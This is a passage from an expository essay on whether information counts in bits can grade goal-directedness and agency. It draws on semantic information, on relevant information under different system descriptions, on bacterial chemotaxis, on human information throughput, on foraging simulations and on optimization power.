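By the bound described above, high entropy makes a system unlikely to be in one of its few living states, but low entropy does not make it likely to be alive. A mouse frozen solid is dead, yet it has lower entropy than a warm one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this weakness and add that a system can keep its entropy low while becoming a different kind of thing, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy.

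They consider several other ways to define viability. One is the probability that the system is in a "viability set", the states from which it can go on maintaining itself. This matches the ordinary idea of staying alive, but specifying the set is extremely difficult even for *E. coli*. Another is the system's distance from thermal equilibrium, which may be undefined for systems that constantly exchange energy with several sources, such as a layer of fluid heated from below and cooled from above. A third is the strength of the flows that keep the system away from equilibrium, but these have no clear relation to the system's ability to maintain itself.

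Later work has added more options, and choosing a goal now means choosing a viability function. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) lists, among others, the work a system has to expend and the change in its stock of a resource such as carbon or phosphorus. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) introduces a viability function for a model of bacteria that swim towards food. In *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025), viability is the probability of staying in a chosen set, and the result depends strictly on when viability is measured. According to *Exo-Daisy World* (2024), practical applications still need effective definitions of viability.

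Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that the scientist, not the system, supplies the viability function, but they see two important differences from a utility function. A viability function must apply to any physical system, whether a rock, a city or a galaxy, whereas utility functions suit particular situations. It might also be possible to derive it objectively from the states towards which the system and its environment tend to settle. The first difference is a real gain because it rules out a function made to fit one mouse's habits, but the second is still only a hope.

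### Goals other than survival

They also argue that a system must almost always exist to achieve anything else, so viability captures a part that nearly all goals share. But the information a system needs to stay alive may be quite different from the information it needs to achieve its goal.

Suppose a keeper feeds the eight-box mouse every evening, whatever it finds during the day. The mouse still uses 3 bits to open the correct box every morning, but scrambling that information no longer affects its survival. The keeper's feeding has therefore reduced the mouse's semantic information about the cheese from 3 bits to zero. A thermostat also scores zero, because it lasts just as long when wired to the wrong room. People who doubt that thermostats have goals of their own may accept that result, but the same test would give a chess player zero for everything she knows about the position on the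 board.

Some goals even conflict with survival. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. If its information about intruders were wrong, it would fly out, find nothing to sting and live, so the information has negative value for the individual bee's survival. The observer can make the value positive by treating the whole colony as the system, but then the result depends on where the observer draws the boundary. Reproduction raises the same problem. Polani and colleagues calculated relevant information for a colony of cells that has to divide its investment between its own persistence and its offspring, and a measure based on persistence alone would ignore the investment in offspring.

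### Goal-directedness without agency

Even for a system that does aim at survival, it is unclear whether the bits would grade goal-directedness or agency. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, separate these two properties, which the semantic-information definition of an autonomous agent conflates. They call a system goal-directed if its organisation favours states in which it can continue to exist. Agency also requires an internal structure that the system itself produces and maintains, and that adjusts the system's interactions with its environment in anticipation of possible futures. A system that recovered from every disturbance but only ever reacted would be goal-directed in their sense but not an agent.

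López-Díaz and Gershenson's account also restricts whose goals count. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, but the standards by which they succeed or fail come from different sources. The thermostat's standard comes from its designer, and on their account, having a goal assigned from outside is one way a system falls short of goal-directedness. The thermostat's 1 bit would then measure how well it serves someone else's goal.

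If they are right, semantic information is a better candidate for grading goal-directedness than for grading agency, the use Kolchinsky and Wolpert proposed. A bacterium that follows a chemical trail and a bird that stores food for the winter both depend on information to survive, but counting the bits does not tell us whether either of them anticipates the future.

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose two measurements to test for anticipation. The first is how much knowing certain internal variables improves predictions of a system's future viability, beyond what its surroundings already reveal. The second is how much disrupting those variables reduces the system's ability to act in ways that keep it viable, compared with equally damaging interference elsewhere. They require both because internal variables may predict the future without influencing what the system does, or influence its behaviour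 without anticipating anything.

Another of their proposed measures does count bits. It averages the information that present sensing carries about later action and that present action carries about later sensing, given the system's internal state and viability. They warn that an engineered control system could score highly on it, so a high score is not enough for agency. They also reject placing systems on a single scale, since the conditions they distinguish can occur without one another, and recommend reporting a profile of several measurements. They describe the whole programme as preliminary.

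## Does the number depend on how the system is described?

Even after people agree on the room, the goal and the success rate, they must still describe the mouse's situation as a list of states, a list of actions and a series of moments at which the mouse acts. Two careful people may describe it differently. Some differences don't affect the required information, but others change it from 10 bits to 1, or from 3 bits to none.

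### Harmless distinctions

Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to paint all eight boxes red or green. If the list of states includes the colour, it has sixteen entries instead of eight, and the entropy of the state rises from 3 bits to 4. The mouse still needs only 3 bits to find the cheese every day. Van Dijk and Polani make the same point about an animal in a forest, which has to know where the trees are but not their colour.

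The proof is short. Write S for the position of the cheese, C for the colour and A for the box the mouse opens. For any policy,

I(S,C;A) = I(S;A) + I(C;A|S)

and the last term is never negative. Take a policy that responds to the colour, and replace it with one that does, for each position, what the old policy did on average over red and green days. The new policy succeeds just as often, because the colour makes no difference to the cheese, and it uses only I(S;A) bits. Responding to the colour therefore never lowers the minimum. Adding the colour to the list doesn't raise the minimum either, since a mouse can always ignore it.

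Copied actions are harmless for the same reason. Suppose the mouse can reach each box by two equally good routes, along the wall or across the floor, and the list of actions has a separate entry for each. With K for the route,

I(S;A,K) = I(S;A) + I(S;K|A)

and a mouse that tosses a coin to choose its route makes the last term zero.

A simulation in *Embodiment and Its Influence on Informational Costs of Decision Density* supports this. An agent on a small grid could move one cell at a time or run a "script", a fixed sequence of moves that it completed without looking. Single moves could already do everything the scripts did. The best policy needed 0.25 bits per decision to reach a corner and 1.28 to reach the centre, with or without scripts.

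Information used, however, can change when the observer records more detail. For example, a mouse might always open box 3 but go along the wall on red days and across the floor on green ones. It uses no bits if the observer records only boxes, and 1 bit if the observer also records colours and routes. The required information is zero either way. Copied actions also affect the measure that grades a system by how well a goal predicts its behaviour, and optimization power depends on how the observer counts outcomes.

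### Distinctions that matter

Coarse-graining, or lumping states together, is safe only if the lumped states call for the same actions. Suppose the list of states records only which half of the row holds the cheese. A policy can respond only to what is on the list, so no policy finds the cheese more than 25% of the time, and no number of bits secures 100%. Reaching 25% also takes 1 bit instead of 0.08, because the mouse now has to go to the correct half every time, whereas with the full list it could reach 25% by choosing the exact box twice as often as chance would.

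Lumping states together can never lower the requirement, because any policy that works with the shorter list of states also works with the longer one and uses the same number of bits. When in doubt, one should therefore keep states separate. The shortest safe list lumps two states only if every action has the same value in both. For a single decision with a given goal and list of actions, this rule determines the states without any arbitrary choice.

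### Which actions count as the same

Renaming the actions can change the number. Mutual information compares what a mouse does in one state with what it does on average, so it depends on which actions in different states share a name. If the names are "open box 1", "open box 2" and so on, the eight-box mouse needs 3 bits. If one of the names is "open the box that smells of cheese", the mouse can take that same action every day and needs 0 bits.

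Polani (2011), in *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, measured the effect of relabelling actions on an 11 by 11 grid. The agent moved north, east, south or west towards a corner, and the best policy needed about 0.166 bits per step. Polani then shuffled the names of the actions separately in each cell, so that "north" could mean a step west in one cell and a step south in the next. The shuffled names stayed fixed, and the agent could adapt to them completely. Its best journeys still took 10.1 steps on average and looked the same to an onlooker, but it now needed more than 1.1 bits per step. Before the shuffle, an agent without any information could reach the corner in 14.5 steps on average by going north or east at random. After the shuffle, an agent without any information took more than 222 steps on average.

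Renaming can also make a task easier. *Embodiment and Its Influence on Informational Costs of Decision Density* describes two hikers on the same path. One uses a map and compass to pick a direction at each fork, while the other follows the signs bearing the path's name and so does the same thing at every fork. The paper uses the term "perfect twist" for an arrangement in which the same named action leads to the goal from everywhere. In its simulations, randomly shuffling the action names raised the information requirement for three goals and lowered it for a goal in the centre of the grid, which ordinary compass directions suit badly.

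An observer who can rename actions freely can reduce any information requirement to zero by giving the best action in every state the name "succeed". Someone must therefore fix the names before relevant information can be what Van Dijk and Polani call "a fundamental invariant" of the task and of how the agent and its environment interact. Polani's rule for fixing them is that an agent with a body "takes its actions with it", so the same actions are available everywhere and each should do roughly the same thing wherever the agent is. This rule excludes "succeed". Whether it also excludes "open the box that smells of cheese" depends on whether the mouse or something outside it does the smelling and steering, and therefore on where the observer draws the boundary between the mouse and its environment.

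### From the nose to the paw

Information about the cheese reaches the nose, then the brain, then the muscles, and finally shows in the box that the mouse opens. Someone has to decide at which point on this path to count the bits. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, they cannot increase along the way. Write W for the position of the cheese, N for the signal from the nose and A for the box the mouse opens. In the memoryless agents that van Dijk and Polani study, the action depends on the world only through what the agent senses, so I(W;A|N) = 0. Expanding the total information in two ways gives

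I(W;N) + I(W;A|N) = I(W;A) + I(W;N|A)

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right is never negative, so I(W;A) ≤ I(W;N).

For example, suppose the mouse in the two-box room smells the correct box on 90% of days. It always tries to open the box it smells, but its paw slips to the other box one time in ten. The signal from its nose carries 0.53 bits about the cheese. The mouse opens the correct box on 82% of days, so its choices carry only 0.32 bits.

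These two figures are also the information the mouse needs for 82% success under two ways of drawing the boundary between mouse and environment. If the paw belongs to the mouse, the action is its choice of box, and the mouse needs 0.32 bits. If the paw is part of the environment, the action is the command to the paw, which has to be correct on 90% of days, and the mouse needs 0.53 bits. Moving the boundary inwards never lowers the requirement, as long as the outside world affects the paw only through the commands.

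The gripper made from a bag of coffee does not meet that condition, because the bag gets its shape directly from the object. The robot's motor commands require no information, but if the bag's shape counts as an action, it has to match one of eight objects, which takes 3 bits. Moving the boundary inwards, from the bag to the motor commands, therefore lowers the number from 3 bits to 0. The number also falls when the mouse's only action is to open the box that smells of cheese. The 3 bits still pass from the cheese to the mouse's legs, but not through the part of the mouse that the observer is counting.

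### Ten steps down a corridor

Time raises a further difficulty. A mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from the box at each end. Cheese is equally likely to be in either box. The mouse can smell which one at every step, and it must get there within ten steps. Any mouse that always succeeds walks straight to the correct box, so all such mice would look the same when filmed from above.

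If the mouse has no memory and chooses "left" or "right" at each step, its choice has to match the side of the cheese every time. That takes 1 bit per step, or 10 bits in total. After the first step, the mouse could infer the side from its own position, but its position is part of the state, so using it also takes 1 bit.

A mouse with one bit of memory can smell the cheese once and follow its memory from then on, so it takes in 1 bit from outside if the memory counts as part of the mouse. If the boundary instead runs between the memory and whatever drives the legs, the memory supplies one bit at each of the nine remaining steps, and the total is 10 bits again.

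A mouse without memory also needs only 1 bit if its actions are "turn" and "keep going". Suppose it always starts facing right, and turning includes taking a step. At the first step it turns if the cheese is on the left, which takes 1 bit. After that it keeps going in either case, and it doesn't need to remember which side the cheese is on because it is already facing that way.

Even this figure depends on the method of counting, because it comes from comparing each step with the average for that step. The published methods instead compare each step with a single average over all steps. A turn makes up one move in twenty, so this method gives 0.29 bits per step and 2.9 bits for the walk. The extra bits arise because a mouse that doesn't know which step it is on also has to find out, at each later step, that this is not the time to turn.

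| Mouse and method of counting | Total for the walk |
|---|---|
| No memory, "left" and "right" | 10 bits |
| The same, with steps half as long | 20 bits |
| One bit of memory, counted as part of the mouse | 1 bit |
| One bit of memory, counted as outside the mouse | 10 bits |
| No memory, "turn" and "keep going", each step compared with its own average | 1 bit |
| The same, all steps compared with one average | 2.9 bits |
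| A single choice, "run to the left end" or "run to the right end" | 1 bit |

Unlike splitting a state, splitting a time step in two can therefore change the number. For the mouse that chooses "left" or "right", the number grows without limit as the steps get shorter.

Cao and Feito's sum avoids this by counting only what each action reveals beyond the earlier ones. It gives 1 bit for every row of the table, since the first step reveals which way the mouse will go. But it treats a mouse without memory as if it could remember. If someone blocks the animals' senses halfway along the corridor, a mouse with memory walks on to the correct end, while a mouse that has to check at every step no longer knows where to go. Because the two mice differ in what they can do, a difference in their scores is not simply an error.

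Longer moments also have drawbacks. In the grid experiments with scripts, penalizing the agent for each decision made it use scripts wherever they saved decisions. The information required per decision then rose from 0.25 to 0.66 bits for the corner and from 1.28 to 2.14 bits for the centre, because a long sequence of moves suits only a few starting cells, so the agent has to tell more cells apart. An animal in the middle of a script also cannot react to anything new. For example, a cat fixes its final jump before taking off and misses if the prey moves unexpectedly.

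### Choosing the description that gives the largest number

Kolchinsky and Wolpert have the same problem with semantic information, and their answer is to choose the boundary, timescale and starting distribution that make the measure largest. The range to choose from is wide. A sensible timescale for people, they point out, could be anything from a tenth of a second, their fastest reaction, to a hundred years. With the boundary and the timescale fixed, one looks for the starting distribution

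p* = argmax ΔV(q), over all distributions q(x₀,y₀)

where ΔV(q) is the value of the system's information, measured in viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe p* as the distribution that the system is "best fit for" in an informational sense. Repeating the search over timescales and boundaries could then pick out the agents in a physical system automatically. They leave testing this to future work.

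The same idea helps with one of the worst cases for required information. If the cheese is always in box 3, a mouse that follows its nose and a mouse with a habit of opening box 3 both score zero. If each mouse is instead scored under the starting distribution that gives it its highest score, the first gets 3 bits, because it would still succeed if the cheese were equally likely to be in any box. The second gets zero under every distribution, because a blind policy could always do as well.

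But the search also gives a high score to a mouse that goes to whichever box a lamp points to. In one possible starting distribution, the lamp always points to the cheese, so the mouse succeeds every day and scores 3 bits, although in the actual room it succeeds one day in eight. One could reply that a frog that snaps at black spots also succeeds only because the spots in its world happen to be flies. Even so, the maximum measures how well the mouse would do in a world that suited it, not how hard it pursues the cheese in this one.

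Maximising over the other choices works less well. The step length has no best value, because shorter steps always give the memoryless corridor mouse a higher total. The boundary has no best value either, because two unconnected mice in separate eight-box rooms require 6 bits when treated as one system, and adding a third raises the total to 9. Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not propose maximising over the names of the actions, but doing so would give even the rock a positive number of bits. Suppose the rock lies at one of 1,024 equally likely spots, its goal is to stay where it is, and its actions are "be at spot 1", "be at spot 2" and so on. It then needs a different action for each spot, which takes 10 bits. If the list also includes "do nothing", the rock needs no information to stay where it is.

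### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, accept that such choices are unavoidable. Working in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, they define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Following earlier work in philosophy, they say an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that nobody can establish whether a system meets any of these four requirements without a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

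For the boundary, they cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or not. An engineer can likewise draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables are in the causal model of it. They too point out that any behaviour fits some goal, so even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal.

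Their argument about adaptation is the most relevant to counting bits. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule does. Required information counts changes in output, so a mouse with eight reflexes scores 3 bits, whereas Kagan and colleagues' Class III requires a change in the rule.

*Agency in Physics* (2020) goes further and treats agency as a way of describing events. On its account, the agent is whichever system someone describes without its physical links to the rest of the world. A gas compresses in the same way whether a person pushes a piston or the wind drives a mass of air down a mountainside, but people usually describe only the piston as something an agent could have left alone. Required information relies on the same omission, because it is a minimum over everything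 the mouse could do, including things that this mouse, with this brain, never would.

Kagan and colleagues reject Abel's conclusion but acknowledge that the boundary between a system and its environment is often fuzzy, particularly when systems are nested inside one another, as all living ones are. In the corridor example, the class they would assign to the mouse depends on where that boundary is drawn. The mouse belongs in Class II if the direction it faces is part of the mouse, because it then carries a trace of what it smelled, and in Class I if the direction is part of its surroundings.

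Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they show only that several frames are plausible, not that all are equally good. They leave open which principles for choosing between frames are defensible. One candidate they mention comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that treating something as an agent is justified when doing so is useful for understanding and predicting it. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they offer no formal definition of a frame and no proof.

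A measure can depend on a frame and still be useful. A train's speed depends on whether the observer is standing on the platform or sitting in another train, but physicists can convert one observer's figure into the other's. Required information can be converted only in some cases. Copying states or actions leaves the number unchanged, and the data processing inequality gives the direction of the change when the boundary moves along a chain. There is no general conversion for new action names or a new step length, so someone has to recalculate the number from scratch. The ranking can also change. The eight-box mouse scores 3 bits, while the corridor mouse scores 10 if its actions are "left" and "right" but only 1 if they are "turn" and "keep going".

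Anyone who reports a grade in bits has to state the boundary, the list of actions, the step length, the state probabilities and whether memory counts as part of the system, and should compare only systems described by the same rules. A system's body can often determine which actions to list. A mouse's legs do the same thing whichever way it is facing, which favours "turn" and "keep going". A lift whose operator has to hold a lever up or down for the whole journey is better described by fixed directions, like "left" and "right". Such rules may be enough to compare two mice. But a mouse and a thermostat have no actions in common, so comparing them requires rules that work across different kinds of body, and nobody has yet shown that such rules give a stable ranking.

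## Do information counts from organisms and simulations rank them sensibly?

Researchers have counted bits in bacteria, in people at work and at play, and in simulated foragers, but none of them set out to grade goal-directedness. Some estimated required information, and others estimated the information a system holds or uses. Others measured only throughput, the number of bits per second needed to specify what a system does, ignoring variations that don't affect its task.

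### Bacteria climbing a gradient

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by chemotaxis, swimming up a gradient of an attractive chemical. It alternates between swimming straight for about a second and tumbling into a random new direction. When the concentration is rising, it tends to swim longer before tumbling, so it drifts slowly towards the source. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) calculated the minimum number of bits per second a cell needs to drift at a given speed. Of these studies, theirs is the closest to the proposal.

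They could not simply use the mutual information between the cell's movements and the chemical signal, because the cell's own swimming creates the signal. Even a cell that ignored the chemical would meet rising concentrations whenever it happened to swim up the gradient. They therefore counted only the information that flows from signal to behaviour, using transfer entropy. With rate-distortion theory, they then found the fastest drift that any tumbling response could achieve at each information rate:

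v/v₀ ≤ F √(I ln 2 / 12D)

Here v is the drift speed, v₀ the swimming speed and I the information rate in bits per second. D measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell off course, and F is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how often and how sharply the cell tumbles. Solving for I gives the required information rate:

I_req = (12D / ln 2) (v / Fv₀)²

Doubling the drift speed therefore takes four times as many bits. A typical cell can drift at about 6% of its swimming speed with 0.01 bits per second. It would need about 1 bit per second to find out before every tumble whether the concentration is rising or falling. A mouse choosing between two boxes with 0.01 bits per trial would open the correct one only 56% of the time, but a bacterium makes so many decisions that an equally slight bias carries it up the gradient.

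Mattingly and colleagues then measured how much information real cells take in. They tracked cells swimming in a uniform concentration to learn what signals their movements would create in a gradient. They also switched the concentration up and down by 10% around hundreds of cells stuck to glass, and measured the activity of CheA, an enzyme that passes the sensors' signal towards the motors. They recorded how much CheA's activity fluctuated when the concentration stayed constant. Together, these measurements gave an information rate of 0.22 bits per second multiplied by the square of the gradient's steepness, measured per millimetre. The team also measured how fast cells drifted in real gradients.

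| Steepness per mm | Drift, as a share of swimming speed | Information reaching the enzyme | Required for that drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.0022 bits/s | 0.0010 bits/s |
| 0.2 | 3.8% | 0.0088 bits/s | 0.0038 bits/s |
| 0.4 | 7.6% | 0.035 bits/s | 0.015 bits/s |

The cells drifted at 66% of the greatest speed possible with the information they took in. The information needed is proportional to the square of the speed, so they needed only about 44% of what they took in. The last column lists this minimum. The information they used must lie between the values in the last two columns, because the motors cannot receive more than the enzyme does and the cell cannot drift that fast on less than the minimum.

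As a grade, the required rate has the same faults we saw with the mouse's three rooms and the coffee-bag gripper. The same cell scores 16 times as high in the steepest gradient as in the shallowest. The score also rises when a cell swims badly. A typical cell tumbles more often than is ideal, which gives it an F of 0.53, so it needs about 3.5 times as many bits as a cell with an F of 1 to reach the same speed.

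### How much a cell could know

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, also estimated the information available. Attractant molecules reach the cell's surface at random moments, so even a perfect sensor would get a noisy signal. In very shallow gradients, the cells encoded at most about 1.4% of the information that the arriving molecules carried. At a steepness of 0.4 per millimetre, the share rose to about 10%, because in a steep gradient the available information levels off and even a poor sensor does fairly well.

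The shortfall comes from noise in the cell's own signalling. Mattingly and colleagues suggest that evolution has not removed it because the cell has to work across a wide range of concentrations and sense many different chemicals, and because better information might take more energy than the benefit justifies. According to the commentary *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), an ideal cell would drift only a few times faster. Another commentary, *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), argues that the way a cell moves shapes its performance as well as the information it gets.

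*A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation* (2026) accounts for the cell's own movement by counting information in both directions. "Reactive" information flows from the signal to the cell's behaviour, and "active" information flows from the behaviour to the signal. Performance depends on the geometric mean of the two, so a cell with twice the active flow can do equally well with half the reactive flow. Real bacteria, grouped by how often they tumble, also navigated comparably well with different balances of the two flows. Two cells that climb equally fast may therefore need different amounts of information from their surroundings. The 2021 formula gives a single minimum for each speed only because it holds the cell's swimming pattern fixed.

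### People at about ten bits per second

The best-known figures for humans measure throughput. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) surveyed measurements from most of a century and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 10 keystrokes a second. Because English is so predictable, each character adds only about 1 bit to the preceding text, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

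| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response to a signal in the laboratory | about 5 |
| Tetris, at a high rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Professional *StarCraft* play | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
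| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The highest figures are several times 10 bits per second, so that number is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Even so, the gap between behaviour and the senses is enormous. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. A single cone can transmit about 270, which is 27 times the typist's output, but nobody would call the cone more goal-directed than the typist.

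Throughput sometimes comes close to required information. To copy a text without mistakes, a typist must take in every bit it contains, whatever method she uses. When she makes up her own sentences, she has no text to match, and the bits measure only how many different things she might have written. Every figure also depends on which differences in behaviour are counted. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing another key changes the text, while pressing the same key slightly harder does not. Zheng and Meister doubt that anyone could define a throughput for dancing or dreaming, which have no criterion of success.

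A system's grade also depends on whether one reports bits per choice or bits per second. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick varied the number of options in a simple choice task and found that reaction time rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* points out that this implies a constant rate of information processing however difficult the task is. At 5 bits per second, choosing among eight options instead of two takes about 0.4 seconds longer. The bits per choice triple, but the bits per second stay the same.

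A botanist might spend ten years looking for an orchid that everyone else believes is extinct. Each morning she chooses which of eight valleys to search, and the right one changes daily with the season and the weather. Her choices require 3 bits a day, or about 11,000 bits in ten years. The typist reaches that total in 18 minutes, perhaps while copying a document she doesn't care about and will stop copying at five o'clock.

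A supporter of the grade could reply that we should also count the map-reading, climbing and questioning of farmers that the botanist does to find the orchid. Counting everything she does would probably put her at about 10 bits per second, level with the typist and with someone who plays Tetris all day, whereas the narrower count puts her far below the typist. Neither count reflects that she has kept to one aim for ten years, which is the best reason for calling her goal-directed.

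### How precisely a forager has to aim

Simulations let researchers change how much information a system has while holding everything else fixed. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) did this in *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* to measure, in bits, the information a forager needs to survive, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call semantic information.

Sowinski and colleagues' forager moves at constant speed across a square on which food keeps appearing and decaying. It burns fuel steadily and dies when its tank is empty. When food comes within sensing distance R, the forager turns towards it and goes straight ahead until the food is within collecting distance r. They added a random error to this direction, of up to a fraction η of a half-turn either way, so each sighting provides log₂(1/η) bits. They ran 10,000 simulated lives at each of 200 noise levels,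 starting every forager with half a tank.

A little noise hardly shortened the foragers' lives, because it only sent them on slightly longer routes to the food. Beyond a critical level they began to miss it, and their lifetimes dropped sharply. The critical amount of information per sighting is

log₂(π / arcsin(r/R))

which is 2.6 bits if the forager can collect food from half its sensing distance and 5 bits if it can collect only from a tenth. This is also the required information for never missing food first sensed at distance R, if the forager picks one direction and sticks to it. A perfect sensor would provide infinitely many bits, since a direction has infinitely many decimal places, and nearly all of them would be useless.

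The formula contains only the two distances. When Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed, its lifetime changed but the critical amount of information did not. That amount also stayed the same when they replaced straight-line searching with three other patterns, although straight-line foragers lived longest and those following a Lévy walk, with widely varying speeds, lived shortest. The amount measures how precisely the forager has to aim, so using it as a grade would make a successful forager and a poor one equally goal-directed, and a forager with a shorter reach more goal-directed than either.

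### Knowing more and eating less

Sowinski and colleagues varied the quality of a sensor. Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas (2010), in *Information Maximization Fails to Maximize Expected Utility in a Simple Foraging Model*, gave every creature the same sensor and varied the creatures' search strategies. They wanted a counterexample to the view that the behaviour best for survival must also be best at handling information.

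In their model, a source of food moves around a ring of sites. On each turn it moves one step clockwise with probability x, one step anticlockwise with probability x, or stays where it is. Food is most plentiful at the source and thins out with distance. The creature can jump to any site, where it learns exactly how far away the source is but not in which direction. Agarwala and colleagues compared three strategies:

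- Infomax goes wherever it will learn most about the source's position.
- Max-Likelihood goes to the site where the source is most likely to be.
- Hybrid follows Max-Likelihood when it knows where the source is, and Infomax when it doesn't.

The strategies differ once a creature knows the source's position. An Infomax creature jumps to a site next to the source. The source will then be zero, one or two steps away, and each distance corresponds to a single position, so the creature can still tell where the source is. A Max-Likelihood creature jumps to the source's position, because the source is more likely to stay than to move in either direction. If the source does move, the creature sees that it is one step away but cannot tell on which side.

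Infomax had the most information on average at every value of x that Agarwala and colleagues studied, from 1/4 to 1/3. But it gathered the most food only when the source moved most unpredictably. Hybrid did best when the source was most predictable, and Max-Likelihood did best in between. The table shows the same pattern in a simplified version, calculated from the model's rules, that counts only the turns when the creature lands on the source itself.

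| Strategy | Turns on which it knows the source's position | Hits, x = 0.26 | Hits, x = 0.30 | Hits, x = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infomax | 100% | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| Hybrid | 60–66% | 36% | 31% | 27% |
| Max-Likelihood | 39–41% | 35% | 33% | 31% |

These figures measure what a creature knows, not the information its actions use or its success requires. The result is therefore evidence against ranking systems by the information they gather, but not against ranking them by required information, which never ranks a less successful creature above a more successful one in the same environment. It also does not refute van Dijk and colleagues' parsimony hypothesis, because an animal that takes in no more information than it needs is doing the opposite of Infomax.

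### Bacteria, flies and typists on one scale

Zheng and Meister found no attempt to measure the information throughput of a whole fly, so they estimated it from published recordings of a tethered fly that tried to turn as its surroundings rotated. The fly's turning force carried 0.62 bits per second of information about the rotation.

| System | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, steepness 0.4 per mm | 0.015 bits per second | Required information |
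| Fly turning with its surroundings | 0.62 bits per second | Information used, for one kind of movement |
| Typist | 10 bits per second | Throughput |
| Forager that collects from half its sensing distance | 2.6 bits per sighting | Semantic information |
| Mouse with eight boxes | 3 bits per trial | Required information |

The bacterium ranks below the fly and the fly below the typist, as most people would expect. But the three figures measure different things, and each depends on the task researchers chose to record. The bacterium's figure falls to 0.001 in the shallowest gradient. The fly's figure covers only one dimension of its flight, and Zheng and Meister expect that a freely moving insect might do better.

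The period over which we average matters just as much. If the mouse has one trial a day, its 3 bits average 0.000035 bits per second, about 1/400 of what the bacterium needs. If we count only the three seconds it might take to choose a box, it needs 1 bit per second and ranks above the fly. Counting bits per trial avoids this problem, but doesn't work for a bacterium swimming up a gradient, which has no trials.

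Zheng and Meister's explanation of the human rate gives another reason for doubt. They suggest that our ancestors lived in a niche where the world was slow enough for 10 bits per second to be enough, and that snails and worms live in slower ones. They leave open whether each species processes information just fast enough to survive. If so, a ranking by bits per second would order species by the pace of the threats and opportunities they face. Machines would rank highest, since organisers of *StarCraft* tournaments already have to slow programs down to a rate of action that humans can sustain.

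These studies better support the older view that bits are a resource that a system uses to perform a task. A bacterium needs four times as many bits to climb twice as fast, and a forager that has enough bits to hit its food gains almost nothing from more. Infomax can get less food because it always keeps track of where the source is. Each of these relationships between bits and performance holds for one kind of system doing one task, and none of the studies provides a way to convert the bacterium's into the typist's.

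## Do information requirements and optimization power agree?

Required information measures how much a system has to take in, while optimization power measures how rarely an outcome at least as good would come about by default or by random choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, explained optimization power in *Optimization* (2008). Both are measured in bits. A mouse that always opens the right one of eight boxes scores 3 on both scales, but the two scores can also differ by a million bits.

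### How small a target the system hits

To calculate optimization power, rank all the possible outcomes by the system's preferences. Then count how many are at least as good as the outcome x that it reached, and compare that with the total:

OP(x) = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as x / all outcomes)

The second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight, including itself, are at least as good. A process with 20 bits of power can hit a target that makes up about a millionth of the possibilities. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would produce a car, so it scores a very large number of bits even though better cars are possible.

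The score depends on the list of outcomes. If the list for the eight-box room is "cheese" and "no cheese", a successful mouse scores 1 bit. If the list has one entry for each box the mouse might open, a successful mouse scores 3 bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reduces this problem by using a default distribution p, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does not act or takes some default action. Optimization power is then the negative logarithm of the default probability of doing at least as well:

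OP(x) = −log₂ p(outcomes at least as good as x)

Splitting an outcome into equally good versions no longer changes the score, but someone has to choose the default. If the default is opening a box at random, finding the cheese scores 3 bits. If the default is staying in the nest, the mouse would never eat, so a single meal scores infinitely many bits.

An action with uncertain results gets the average score of its outcomes. With random choice as the default, a mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 bits but needs only 1.72 bits of information. A mouse that picks at random scores 0.375 bits because it sometimes finds the cheese by chance, but it needs no information.

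### Versions that use utilities

A ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. A utility function contains this information, but its zero point and units are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. A sound measure should not depend on the choice of units.

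One version in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* measures every utility from the worst outcome, then calculates what fraction of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Changing the units doesn't affect this fraction. But according to the post, adding an outcome with a hugely negative utility and no chance of occurring can push the score as low as one likes, because nearly all the expected utility then comes from avoiding that outcome.

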